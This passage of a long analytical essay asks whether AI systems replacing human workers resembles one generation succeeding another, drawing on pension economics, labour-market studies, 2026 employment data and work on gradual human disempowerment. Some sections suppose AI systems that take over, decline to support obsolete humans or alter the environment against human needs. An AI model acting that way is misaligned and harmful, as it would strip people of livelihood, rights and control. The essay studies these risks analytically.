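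A slow takeover helps older people mainly by giving the other causes time to work. It doesn't protect anyone by itself. Settlers took centuries to displace some hunter-gatherer peoples, who ended up with no more than if they had been displaced quickly.

### The expectation of growing old

Every young person who does not die early will grow old. Economists study the effects of this with overlapping-generations models, in which each generation lives for a while alongside the generations before and after it.

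Paul Samuelson set out the basic problem in 1958, in *An Exact Consumption-Loan Model of Interest*. In his model, all goods spoil, so workers cannot store anything for their retirement. Retired people cannot borrow from workers because they would die before repaying the loan. But everyone can eat in old age if workers feed the retired and the next generation of workers feeds them in turn. Each generation is then repaid by a younger one rather than by the people it helped.

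A selfish worker might still prefer to keep her food and hope that the next generation feeds her anyway. Peter Hammond argued in *Charity: Altruism or Cooperative Egoism?* (1975) that selfish people can keep the arrangement going if each generation supports only those who supported their own elders. Under this rule, a worker who refuses goes hungry in old age. The punishment is credible because those who withhold food from her keep it for themselves and still qualify for support when they are old.

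Jacques Crémer applied similar reasoning to firms and other organisations in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (1986). A partner in her last year before retirement has no future reward to work for, but her juniors do, so the organisation can keep going even though each member eventually loses that incentive. Michihiro Kandori extended the result to a wide range of situations in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* (1992). If people overlap for long enough and care enough about the future, they can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than they could guarantee themselves alone.

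That generality limits what the theory can predict. A society in which no one supports the old is also stable, because a single worker who starts giving has no reason to expect anything back. The models explain how selfish people could look after the old, but whether they do depends on which custom they happen to have and on how much they give up by following it.

A small example makes the costs visible. Suppose there are two workers for every retired person. Each worker gives up 10 units of income, so each retired person receives 20. A worker values income in old age at 0.8 of income now, which makes her future 20 worth 16 today. Let *p* be the probability that the arrangement survives until she retires. Supporting the old then pays when

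*p* × 0.8 × 20 ≥ 10, so when *p* ≥ 0.625.

She needs to think that the arrangement has at least a five-in-eight chance of lasting. The threshold changes with her circumstances:

| The worker's position | Supporting the old pays when | Lowest *p* that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to reach old age | 16*p* ≥ 10 | 0.625 |
| 70% likely to reach old age | 11.2*p* ≥ 10 | 0.89 |
| 50% likely to reach old age | 8*p* ≥ 10 | None |
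| Certain to reach old age, but support costs 18 in a famine | 16*p* ≥ 18 | None |
| Never grows old | 0 ≥ 10 | None |

The middle rows may help to explain the killings. The young in those societies also expected to age, which suggests that this expectation alone doesn't protect the old. But fewer of them could count on a long old age. Sokolovsky writes that only about 10% of people born in tribal societies lived past sixty, compared with well over 80% in the United States. Most of the others died as children, so a working adult had better odds than 10%, though still worse than today's. In a bad season, supporting a frail person could also be an enormous burden. This explanation is plausible, but Glascock's figures don't test it.

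Smetters uses the same kind of model to explain why retired Americans receive so much. He divides voters into the young, the middle-aged and the old. The young would vote against a public pension because they could earn more by investing their contributions. The old vote for it, since they have finished paying. The middle-aged cast the deciding votes, and they side with the old because voting against the pension would not recover what they paid when they were young.

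Suppose the worker in the example pays her 10 in two halves, one when young and one in middle age. By middle age she has only 5 left to pay, and retirement is closer, so she might value her future 20 at 0.9 of its amount. She gains by keeping the scheme if 18*p* ≥ 5, which requires a *p* of only about 0.28. As she gets older, she would vote to keep the scheme at lower and lower values of *p*.

An ageing population, by contrast, gives workers less reason to support the retired. The OECD expects the number of people aged 65 and over for every 100 aged 20 to 64 to rise from 33 in 2025 to 52 in 2050, which means a fall from three potential workers for each older person to fewer than two. If *n* workers give 10 each to one retired person, she gets 10*n*, and supporting her is worthwhile for them when *p* ≥ 1.25/*n*. The lowest acceptable *p* therefore rises from about 0.41 at the 2025 ratio to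 0.65 at the 2050 ratio. Young Americans also have a reason to lower their estimate of *p*. The Congressional Budget Office projects that the main Social Security fund will run out of reserves by 2032, the American Action Forum reports. Unless Congress acts, the programme could then pay only what current taxes bring in. But the programme can shrink without collapsing, and a reduced pension is still worth something.

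Expecting to grow old is one of several reasons people treat the old decently. A woman of thirty with a fatal illness does not expect to grow old, but she does not usually rob her grandmother. Baker and Jacobsen cite recent research that finds moderate altruism behind transfers within families. Expecting to grow old matters most for large, costly, impersonal support such as pensions, which affection for particular people does little to motivate.

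This cause is missing for AI systems, because a successor that never grows old gets nothing back for the 10 it gives, whatever the value of *p*. Smetters traces the whole arrangement to the biological fact that "we grow older, not younger." The expectation of ageing is therefore a relevant difference between young people and AI systems.

Pensions could also fail before AI systems took over. Suppose workers learned that in thirty years AI systems would do nearly all the work and would feel no obligation to retired humans. The last human workers to pay for pensions would receive none themselves, so out of self-interest they would stop paying. The workers just before them would foresee this and stop as well, and by the same reasoning so would today's workers. A tax on what AI systems produce could fund pensions instead, but only while people who wanted pensions still controlled the government.

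### Would AI systems protect the obsolete?

A defender of the comparison can reply that AI systems also grow old in the relevant sense, because the best model one year is mediocre the next. A system that expects later systems to surpass it might want a rule that the strong leave the weak their lives and property, for the same selfish reason that a 40-year-old worker wants pensions to continue.

The system would first have to care what happened to it after it became obsolete. A system trained to complete tasks might be indifferent to retirement. Another might expect to carry its aims and memories into each new model and so never become dependent. If the system does care and cannot avoid becoming dependent, then with the same numbers as before, it gives up 10 now to support obsolete AIs and receives 20 later, which is worthwhile if *p* is at least 0.625.

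Humans are not yet part of this bargain. Let the extra cost of including them be *h*, and compare two rules. Under the narrow rule, the system supports only retired AIs, pays 10 and has a probability *p*₁ of receiving support later. Under the broad rule, it supports humans too, pays 10 + *h* and has a probability *p*₂. It does better under the broad rule when

16*p*₂ − 10 − *h* ≥ 16*p*₁ − 10, so when *p*₂ − *p*₁ ≥ *h*/16.

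If including humans leaves the system 2 units worse off, the broad rule has to raise the system's own chance of support by at least 12.5 percentage points to make up for the loss. If both rules are equally likely to last, the system is 2 units better off leaving humans out, however much it fears obsolescence. That fear gives it a reason to include humans only if abandoning them would also endanger retired AIs.

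Hanson gives a reason to think it might, because breaking one set of contracts could lead to others being broken. In 2010 he recommended that humans and robots use the same institutions within each group as between the groups. If both kept their money in the same banks and recorded their land in the same registers, it would be hard to take one group's property without frightening the other. Including humans might also cost very little. In an economy a thousand times richer than today's, providing food and housing for everyone alive could bring *h* down to 0.016, and a gain of a tenth of a percentage point would then justify the broad rule.

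But *h* covers everything that humans need, including things that AI systems might want to change. A commenter on Hanson's post imagines AIs voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal and feeds fires. Such systems could lose far more by leaving the air alone than by paying any pension.

There is also plenty of evidence that people can narrow a rule and keep the rest of it. Austria and Belgium gave full increases only to smaller pensions, and this did not put the smaller pensions at risk. Slave-owning societies enforced contracts among free people for centuries. Some societies in Glascock's sample killed the decrepit old but honoured the able-bodied old, even though any member might one day become decrepit. An AI system that protected retired AIs but not humans would not run even that risk, since it will never become human. It would also be easy to tell retired AIs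 from humans. The reply therefore works only if humans and AI systems are so entangled in the same accounts, titles and courts that a rule for retired AIs alone would be hard to write or dangerous to enforce.

### Which causes could carry over to AI?

AI systems cannot be people's kin, but they might be taught to respect them. Companies train their systems to treat people well, much as the parents in Simmons's survey taught their children to respect the old, and some of that training may last.

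The people who build and deploy AI decide whether turnover is slow, and so far it hasn't been. AI agents improved sharply on the Remote Labor Index's freelance jobs in about thirteen months, less time than a junior employee usually needs to get a first promotion. A handover lasting decades would give law and training more time to work, but governments or companies would have to choose it.

The arrival of AI does not by itself cancel anyone's property rights or right to vote, although votes may count for less when governments no longer need people's labour. But the protection these rights give older people depends, more than it appears to, on younger people expecting to grow old. A majority supports pensions because the middle-aged will soon be old, and everyone saving for old age supports protecting an eighty-year-old's savings. That majority might grow if only humans voted, since nearly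 all of them would depend on support from the AI economy, but it could disappear if AI systems also voted or made the decisions.

The expectation of ageing itself cannot protect humans from AI systems except through a rule too broad to narrow.

The ethnographic record gives some support to defenders of the comparison. The frail people whom others killed had relatives, and their successors would themselves grow old, so the two protections that AI cannot reproduce did not save them. They mostly lacked stored wealth and a state that paid pensions, and an AI economy could supply both in abundance. But nobody has seen wealth and a state protect the old without the other two protections, because the people who have run every state so far had parents and expected to grow old.

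## Would a wave of AI workers affect jobs and wages as a wave of new human workers does?

The best evidence for the generational comparison comes from the labour market. In 1950, about 59 million Americans had civilian jobs and the unemployment rate was 5.3%. By 2024, the baby boomers had grown up, most women had taken paid work, tens of millions of immigrants had arrived, and 161 million people had jobs. Yet unemployment was 4.0%. If AI systems are like one more group of new workers, we would expect the economy to absorb them too.

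### Why new workers don't use up the jobs

New workers create work as well as doing it. A young plumber rents a flat, eats in cafés and buys shoes, and her spending pays other people's wages. Employers also respond, because a second workshop becomes worth opening once there are plumbers to staff it. Many people instead assume that an economy has a fixed number of jobs, so each one taken leaves one fewer for everybody else. Economists call this the lump of labour fallacy, after a phrase that David Schloss used in 1891 about workmen who did less than they could in order to leave work for others.

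Some people may still lose. An older plumber in the same town may have to cut his prices, and economists have tried to measure how large such losses are.

David Card and Thomas Lemieux studied competition between age groups in *Can Falling Supply Explain the Rising Return to College for Younger Men?* (2001). They used surveys from the United States, Britain and Canada to track the pay gap between men with a university degree and men who had stopped at secondary school. In the United States, the gap doubled for younger men over 30 years but hardly changed for older men. They traced this to slower growth in university education, starting with people born in the early 1950s, which made young graduates scarcer than they would otherwise have been. If employers could freely swap a 30-year-old graduate for a 55-year-old one, that scarcity would have raised graduates' pay at every age.

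Card and Lemieux concluded that younger and older men with the same schooling are close but imperfect substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of roughly 4 to 6. At an elasticity of 5, a 10% rise in the number of young workers relative to older ones lowers young workers' relative pay by about 2%. Members of a large cohort therefore bear part of the wage loss it causes.

Governments have sometimes acted on the fallacy by encouraging older people to retire and make room for the young. *Social Security Programs and Retirement around the World: The Relationship to Youth Employment* (2010), edited by Jonathan Gruber and David Wise, tested the idea. Teams in 12 rich countries compared the employment of older and younger people over several decades and studied reforms that had moved many older people out of work. They found no sign that this helped the young. France, for example, lowered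 its pension age from 65 to 60 in 1983, and youth unemployment was higher two years later, though the economy was also weak at the time. Where more older people worked, more young people usually did too. A boom raises employment at all ages, which could hide some displacement of young workers by older ones, so the teams tried to control for economic growth.

The most famous test of how a wave of new workers affects jobs and wages is the Mariel boatlift. Between May and September 1980, about 125,000 Cubans sailed from the port of Mariel to Florida. Roughly half settled in Miami, enlarging the city's labour force by 7%. Card compared Miami with Atlanta, Houston, Los Angeles and Tampa in *The Impact of the Mariel Boatlift on the Miami Labor Market* (1990), and found almost no effect on the wages or unemployment of less-skilled workers, including Cubans who had come earlier.

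George Borjas disputed this in *The Wage Impact of the Marielitos* (2017). Most of the refugees had not finished secondary school, so he looked only at non-Hispanic men aged 25 to 59 who also had not finished, and found that their wages had fallen by 10% to 30%. Giovanni Peri and Vasil Yasenov replied that this left a few dozen Miami men a year at most, and they found no fall in larger samples. Michael Clemens and Jennifer Hunt noticed that the survey had begun to include more low-paid black men in Miami at about the same time, which would have lowered the average even if no one's pay had changed. Borjas replied that the fall remained after he adjusted for race.

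The evidence leans towards Card, though the group Borjas chose was the one most like the refugees, as well as the smallest and hardest to measure. Nobody in the dispute claims that the boatlift ruined Miami's workers in general. It is still unclear what happens to people whose skills the newcomers match exactly, which is the position many people fear AI will put them in.

### Spending, copying and speed

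Economies absorb human newcomers partly because the newcomers spend their wages. In a later study of Mariel, Örn Bodvarsson and colleagues found that the refugees' own spending raised the demand for labour in Miami. Human newcomers also cannot work for less than they need to live on. They usually arrive slowly, because it takes about 20 years to raise and train a worker, and nobody can copy a good one. Each has a limited range of skills, so existing workers can usually move to work the newcomers do less well.

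The economy need not run short of spending just because AI systems, unlike human workers, don't buy things. If a firm replaces a clerk who earns $40,000 a year with software that costs $5,000, the other $35,000 goes to the firm's owners as profit or to its customers as lower prices, and they spend or invest it. But the money reaches different people, because new human workers own their labour and are paid for it, while a few companies may own the labour of millions of AI systems.

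Grace (2026), in *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys*, describes AI as both a flood of cheap thinking and the arrival of "new guys", her term for agents that pursue their own goals. Until now, thinking has come almost entirely from human brains. She notes that a growing population both supplies more thinking and needs more of it. AI adds to the supply without adding a matching number of people who need doctors, teachers and accountants.

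AI workers would still create more work, because more projects are worth doing when the thinking they require costs less. Economists call the belief that the amount of work is fixed the lump of labour fallacy, and they are right to reject it. But when all the new workers were human, the extra work had to go to humans, since nobody else could do it. An employer with capable AI can start another copy of the AI to do the extra work, so the growth in work is a poor reason to expect that people will be hired to do it.

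Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of AI, made a rough estimate in 2022 of how many copies of an AI could run at once. He assumed that training the first AI able to do nearly any job a person can do at a computer would take 10³⁰ calculations, and that each copy would need 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computing power used for training could then run copies for a total of 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6% of the world's 5 billion people of working age.

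A commenter objected that a developer who had spent everything on training an AI couldn't afford to run it. Karnofsky answered that investors who had paid for the gamble would probably pay as much again once it had worked. The number of copies the developer could run depends heavily on his assumptions. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, there would be 30 million instead of 300 million. Even 30 million would be a very large number of skilled workers to gain in a year, and their owner could use the earnings to rent more computers.

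Human turnover is much slower. With a career of 45 years, about 2% of workers retire and make way for younger ones each year. Suppose AI labour starts out equal to 1% of the human workforce and doubles every year. It reaches 2% after one year, 4% after two and 64% after six, and it passes 100% in the seventh year. Slower doubling gives people more time:

| AI labour doubles every | It equals the human workforce after | Share of human workers who retire in that time |
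|---|---|---|
| Year | 6.6 years | 15% |
| 2 years | 13 years | 30% |
| 5 years | 33 years | 74% |

At the fastest of these rates, most workers would live through the whole change in the middle of their careers, while at the slowest, most of those who began in the old economy could retire before it ended. Epoch AI has estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips, which run much of the world's AI, has more than doubled each year since 2019. That growth doesn't translate directly into a number of AI workers, because later systems may need more or less computing power per task, but it makes a yearly doubling of AI workers a plausible assumption.

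New workers also need tools, buildings and machines, and these take time to build. In a standard textbook model, output is *A* × *K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3), where *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, and *A* is the level of technology. When employers compete for workers, the wage is

*w* = (2/3) × *A* × (*K*/*L*)^(1/3).

If *L* rises by 7%, as in Miami, and nothing else changes, wages fall by about 2%. A noisy survey could miss a fall that small, and it fades as employers invest. If AI systems that work as well as people make *L* eight times as large, wages halve. With labour doubling as above, that would take between nine and ten years. Wages would return to their starting level if investment also raised *K* eightfold, or if AI sped up invention enough to double *A*.

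### The price of an hour's work

The model treats AI systems as perfect substitutes for people, but the Remote Labor Index and Epoch AI's tests showed that today's systems are not. As long as AI is good at some tasks and bad at others, it resembles a newcomer with limited skills. Existing workers can move to the tasks it does badly, and their pay may even rise if they use AI for the rest.

Suppose, however, that an AI system could do an hour of bookkeeping as well as a person and rented for $0.50. No employer would then pay a human more than $0.50 for that hour. A human newcomer might accept low pay, but if food and housing cost her $3 for each hour she works, she can't keep working for less. Competition from AI can therefore hold wages below $3 indefinitely, which competition from other people can't do for long. The bookkeeper can earn more only by finding work that AI can't do equally well,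 or work for which customers want a human, such as leading a funeral or playing professional tennis.

Card and Lemieux found that a larger supply of young workers lowered young workers' pay relative to that of older workers, which partly protected the older workers. A bookkeeper would not have this protection if AI were a perfect substitute. Employers would pay the same for the same work from either, so the bookkeeper's wage would fall with the price of AI labour.

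### If computing power is scarce

An AI system rents for $0.50 an hour only if nobody can make more money with it elsewhere. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economist Noah Smith built an optimistic argument on this and on comparative advantage, the principle that someone who is worse at everything can still be worth employing because those who are better have limited time. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs one, because typing would take time away from surgery.

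Suppose AI systems are better than people at both drug design and bookkeeping, but there are too few computers to do everything. A drug company will pay $200 to use one system for an hour. In that hour the system could instead do bookkeeping that would take a person four hours. An employer who needs the books done must either pay $200 for the AI or hire a person for four hours. If the books are worth $200 to her, she would pay the person up to $50 an hour, so a human bookkeeper can earn a good wage even though the AI is four times as fast.

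More generally, if an AI rents for *R* an hour and a person needs *k* hours to do what it does in one, an employer will pay the person at most *R*/*k* an hour. People can live on their wages only while *R*/*k* is at least what they need per hour, here $3. If *k* is 4, the AI must rent for at least $12 an hour.

Smith's argument is sound as long as computing power stays scarce. But a rent of $200 gives companies a strong reason to build more computers. As they use the new ones for less and less profitable tasks, the rent will fall. If it falls to $2, the bookkeeper can earn at most $0.50 an hour. Comparative advantage means there is still work for her to do, but not that it will pay enough to buy food.

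She can also lose even if the rent stays high. If AI systems improve until they do in an hour what takes her 100 hours, a rent of $200 supports a wage of only $2. Hiring people may also bring extra costs, since someone has to check their work and wait for it. In a fast automated office, the delay alone could cost more than the work is worth. AI systems and people also both need energy and land. If data centres bid up the price of electricity and farmland, the $3 a person needs to live may become $6. Smith recognised this last danger and suggested that governments might have to limit how much energy AI could use.

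Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled the transition to AGI, meaning AI that can perform every task a human can, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). In their model, machines take over increasingly complex tasks. If enough tasks always remain too complex for machines, people always have valuable work and wages may rise forever. If human abilities have an upper limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can fall even earlier if automation displaces workers faster than new capital creates work for them. Resources in fixed supply make the decline worse.

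Pascual Restrepo reached a less gloomy conclusion about pay in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He assumed that computers could do all economically valuable work and that computing power kept growing. Some work might still go to people, but their wages would approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, which is the *R*/*k* of the example. Wages would not necessarily be low, because that computing power might be valuable. But labour's share of total income would shrink towards zero, since computing power would keep growing and the number of people would not. If half of all workers stopped working, today's economy would collapse, but the economy in Restrepo's model would be almost unaffected.

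Barnett argued in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), written for Epoch AI, that a vast supply of AI workers could push human wages below the cost of keeping a person alive, because land and other capital could not grow as fast as the number of AI workers. He did not think this meant people would starve, since they might own shares in the AI economy or receive public support, as many retired people do now. This fits the comfortable future he had described to Dung, but that comfort would depend on whether other people and institutions respected those claims to property and support.

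The three analyses disagree less than their titles suggest, because all of them make wages depend on what remains scarce. If human ability stays scarce, people do well. If computing power stays scarce, people can still earn a living as long as they are not too slow. If human ability and computing power both become abundant while land and energy stay scarce, wages can fall below what a person needs to live.

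### Horses

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared human workers to farm horses, whose role tractors had first reduced and then ended. He expected machines to do something similar to human labour. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960.

For decades, new machines made horses more useful. Railways took over long-distance haulage, but they also brought more goods to the stations, and horses carried those goods the last few miles. Gregory Clark, in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), puts the peak for working horses in England at 3.25 million in 1901, more than a century after the steam engine. By 1924 there were fewer than 2 million. Clark remarks that there was always some wage at which all the horses could have kept their jobs, but it wouldn't have paid for their feed. The horses still had a comparative advantage in some work, but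 their *R*/*k* had fallen below the cost of their feed.

The example of the horse shows that machines can create work for a group for a long time and then stop, which weakens any confident forecast based on the employment figures since 1950. But it is a single counterexample, like the peaceful young in Grilo's argument, and does not show that the same will happen to people.

Horses had only a few uses, such as pulling, carrying and being ridden, and the petrol engine took over all of these. People can learn thousands of occupations, and they moved from farms to factories and then to offices as machines took over their work. People are also the customers, so anything they prefer to buy from other people remains a human job. If AI systems could learn every new occupation as fast as it appeared, being able to switch occupations would no longer help people find work, except in jobs where customers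 want a human.

Horses also had no savings, shares or votes to fall back on when their labour lost its value, and their owners could sell them for meat. People who lost their wages would keep their property and political rights at first, though their political influence might weaken once nobody needed their work. So although horses are a good guide to what can happen to wages, they are a poor guide to what would happen to people afterwards.

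### The evidence from 2026

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for the first effects of AI on jobs, using monthly payroll records from ADP, a company that handles pay for many American employers. They followed 3.5 to 5 million workers at a fixed set of firms and sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do.

They found no general loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations. But the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations, which include software development and customer service, while rising by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as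 fast as in the other three groups (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, this gap was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

Employers had hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Employment fell most in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work. One possible reason young workers were affected is that language models are good at what people learn from textbooks, which is most of what a new graduate offers, and worse at what people learn from years of practice. Base pay hardly differed between jobs exposed to AI and other jobs, perhaps because employers are slow to change salaries.

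Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and three of their own results are reasons for caution. When they allowed for how many graduates work in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. Something other than AI might have been hurting graduates, but AI itself may hurt them because it does graduate work. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, so part of their later decline only reversed that boom. But by November 2022 they were back to about their earlier level relative to other jobs, and they have since fallen about 17 points further. Finally, national survey data for 2022 to 2024 show a gap of only about 2 points, which could easily be chance, while the payroll records for the same period show 13.

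Working from home may explain part of the decline. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely those that people can do from home, with a correlation of 0.77 between the two rankings. Considered separately, AI exposure and the ability to work from home predicted similar falls in the share of new hires who were junior. When Lambert and Schindler included both at once, remote work still predicted the fall, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Remote work could matter because managers find it harder to train and supervise beginners they rarely meet.

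The Stanford team repeated this analysis as closely as they could with their payroll records, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. They also found the gap among jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, which remote work can hardly explain. Lambert and Schindler say that their findings don't rule out large effects of AI. Because AI and remote work affect mostly the same occupations, it's unlikely that either team has fully separated their effects.

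Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the US government's monthly household survey to measure unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026. They expected any effect of AI to show up then, because most graduates start looking for work in summer and firms had begun to use AI much more widely. Unemployment in this group was 7.3%, according to Reporter.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων;* TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* reports that it had ranged from 6.3% to 7.8% in earlier summers since 2022.

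Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one. This added nearly 2 percentage points to the rate, but there was still no statistically significant rise in 2026. Recent graduates also did not do significantly worse than older graduates or young people without degrees.

These results and the Stanford study could both be right, though they seem to conflict. A graduate who fails to become a programmer may find work in a hotel and no longer count as unemployed. In the payroll records, total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the losses in exposed ones. If AI is the cause, the young have so far moved to other work, as the history of labour markets would suggest. They may still lose pay and experience, which an unemployment rate doesn't measure.

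European figures are mixed too. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that Germany's ifo Institute found that full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in occupations highly exposed to AI had fallen 14% since 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000, while total employment in those occupations grew by 1.8%. But Eurofound, an agency of the European Union, found no disproportionate effect on young people across the Union. In 2019, 27.7% of newly hired young people went into occupations where workers use AI heavily, and in 2025, 30.3% did. Hiring of young people slowed after 2022, but hiring of workers in their thirties and forties slowed by about the same proportion.

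Some economists doubt that AI has had much effect. EPI's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen among young Americans without degrees, fewer of whom work in occupations exposed to AI. This suggests that the job market is weak overall, but it does not explain why young people's employment fell in exposed jobs and grew in others. In NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the economist Anders Humlum cites a study of more than 21,000 American firms. At those that invested most in AI, the number of entry-level workers grew by 12% in the two years after they adopted it. But firms that are already growing can more easily afford AI, and they may be taking business from competitors, which then hire less.

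Young people's employment in American occupations exposed to AI has probably fallen behind, and AI is a plausible cause of part of the gap. AI has not detectably raised graduate unemployment. All of this evidence concerns AI systems that most firms still use as assistants, so we can infer little from it about how systems able to do a whole job would affect wages.

### The wrong generation

If AI is behind the gap, its effect differs from ordinary turnover, in which young people come in at the bottom and older people leave at the top. Here the newcomers are AI systems, and young people lose their places while workers over 30 mostly keep theirs. Older workers may even move down to compete with young people for entry-level jobs. According to Indeed figures in *The Capability Transfer* (2026), 30% of applications for these jobs in May 2026 came from people with more than ten years' experience.

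Young workers also have less to fall back on than the older workers they would normally replace. A worker who loses her job at 63 usually has some savings, perhaps a house, and will soon have a pension. A 23-year-old who cannot find a first job has none of these, and she misses the years in which she would have learned to do what AI still does badly. If firms train too few beginners now, they will have too few experienced workers in 20 years, and they may then use AI for senior jobs too.

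The way this is happening gives the comparison some support. A firm that stops hiring but keeps its staff replaces people only as they leave, which would be about 2% a year if everyone stayed until retirement. Nobody would be dismissed because of AI, and the change would take as long as one generation takes to replace another, but after those 45 years the firm would have no human workers left.

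## Would people keep political influence if governments no longer needed their labour?

A country whose firms employ no people can still hold elections. Its citizens could vote to tax the AI companies and share out the money, and the comfortable future Barnett describes may depend on their power to do so. But governments might stop listening to voters whose work and taxes they no longer need.

### Influence that comes from being needed

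Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies even if every AI system did what its operator asked. Grace's chain from unemployment to extinction, by contrast, would not hold in that case.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. It is also because these institutions need human labour, so a government that ruined its people would also ruin itself. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived in a society without it.

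| What people supply | How it gives them influence | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on their pay | Governments gain from educated, productive citizens who pay willingly | Taxes on AI companies' profits |
| Soldiers and police | They can refuse orders, especially orders to harm people like themselves | Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance |
| Work in firms and offices | They can strike, resign or use their judgement | AI agents |
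| An audience | Ideas and customs spread only if people take them up | AI systems that communicate with each other |

The last row is the least obvious. An idea that kills or impoverishes the people who hold it usually dies out with them, but AI systems could keep such an idea going. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, praises the point that until now every lasting culture has had to keep people productive, and so alive.

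People could lose political influence without anyone intending it. A firm that insists on human managers may lose business to one that uses AI, and a government that insists on human officers may fall behind its rivals. When people lose influence over one institution, their influence over others weakens too. Suppose that AI puts most people out of work and the government pays them all an income. They can still meet their basic needs, but they now depend on the government for money, and it no longer depends on their taxes. Meanwhile, the AI companies have grown rich enough to lobby ministers and pay for campaigns. Voters have used the state to replace their lost wages, but they now have less control over it.

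A basic income would give people without jobs money, but, as jesswhittles points out in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, it leaves open how they would have power. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that people living on a basic income might become full-time activists, because political pressure would be their only way to increase it. Governments would then have a motive to sideline them. Duvenaud said that "life can only get so bad when you're needed", and he thinks Western states have treated their people well for two or three centuries because they needed them.

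### Retired people as a counterexample

Retired people do little paid work, yet they vote more than the young and receive far more public money per head. A group can therefore keep its political influence long after its labour is no longer needed. If governments stopped needing people's work, that alone would not mean people's votes no longer counted.

Kulveit and colleagues' claim is about a society that needs hardly anyone's work, whereas pensioners live under governments that still need nurses, engineers and soldiers. Pensioners are also a minority, most of them have working relatives, and they paid taxes for decades before they retired. Any of these facts might explain why they keep their influence.

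Rich democracies pay benefits to people who have never earned a wage because of a severe disability from birth, so past contributions can't be essential for state support. They would also be a poor basis for claims on an AI economy, because the great-grandchildren of today's workers couldn't say that they had helped to build it.

The fact that pensioners are a minority matters mainly because it makes them cheaper to support. If AI multiplied a country's income many times over, supporting everybody might also be cheap.

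It is harder to rule out that pensioners may keep their influence because they have working relatives and the state still needs workers. In late 1995, the French government tried to make railway workers and other public employees work longer for a full pension. The railway workers stopped the trains for about three weeks, and the government withdrew the plan. Pensioners could not have stopped the trains by themselves, and the railway workers could not have done so either if AI had been driving them.

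But doing necessary work seems to give people influence only when they can safely refuse to do it. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of Qatar's population and do most of its work, but they cannot vote, and the authorities can deport them if they strike. Qatari citizens get free health care and secure government jobs, although the economy needs their labour much less.

Qatar's citizens are also a closer parallel than pensioners to people in an AI economy, because the citizens as a whole rely on others to do most of the work. They live very well but have little political influence. The emir appoints the government, and in 2024 Qatar stopped electing its advisory council after a single election. Kulveit and colleagues call a similar outcome relative disempowerment. They distinguish it, as Barnett does in his exchange with Dung, from a future of poverty, which they call absolute disempowerment.

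### What oil money does to governments

Qatar is a rentier state, meaning its government gets most of its income from a resource such as oil or gas and needs little tax from its citizens. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect AI to put every government in this position. They think states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten those in power, and that once AI brings in the money, states and companies will have little reason to pay for schools, hospitals or wages.

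Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022. Oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies and their business customers reached similar proportions, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

Oil states don't all treat their people alike. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, two dictatorships that each earned slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for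 taxing the use of AI, names Oman among the oil states where most citizens "live in abject poverty", but the mortality figures make that hard to believe.

Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers share the money to stay in power when they face a serious threat of revolt, and keep it when they feel safe. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would help people in an AI-run dictatorship, because surveillance could expose a revolt early and drones could defeat it. They also point out that a ruler who shares wealth out of fear can stop once the danger has passed.

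### Does oil weaken democracy?

A comparison of two dictators doesn't show what would happen to a democracy. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* wanted evidence beyond rentier states and more concrete scenarios. But the research on oil is extensive, and it supports a more precise answer than either paper suggests.

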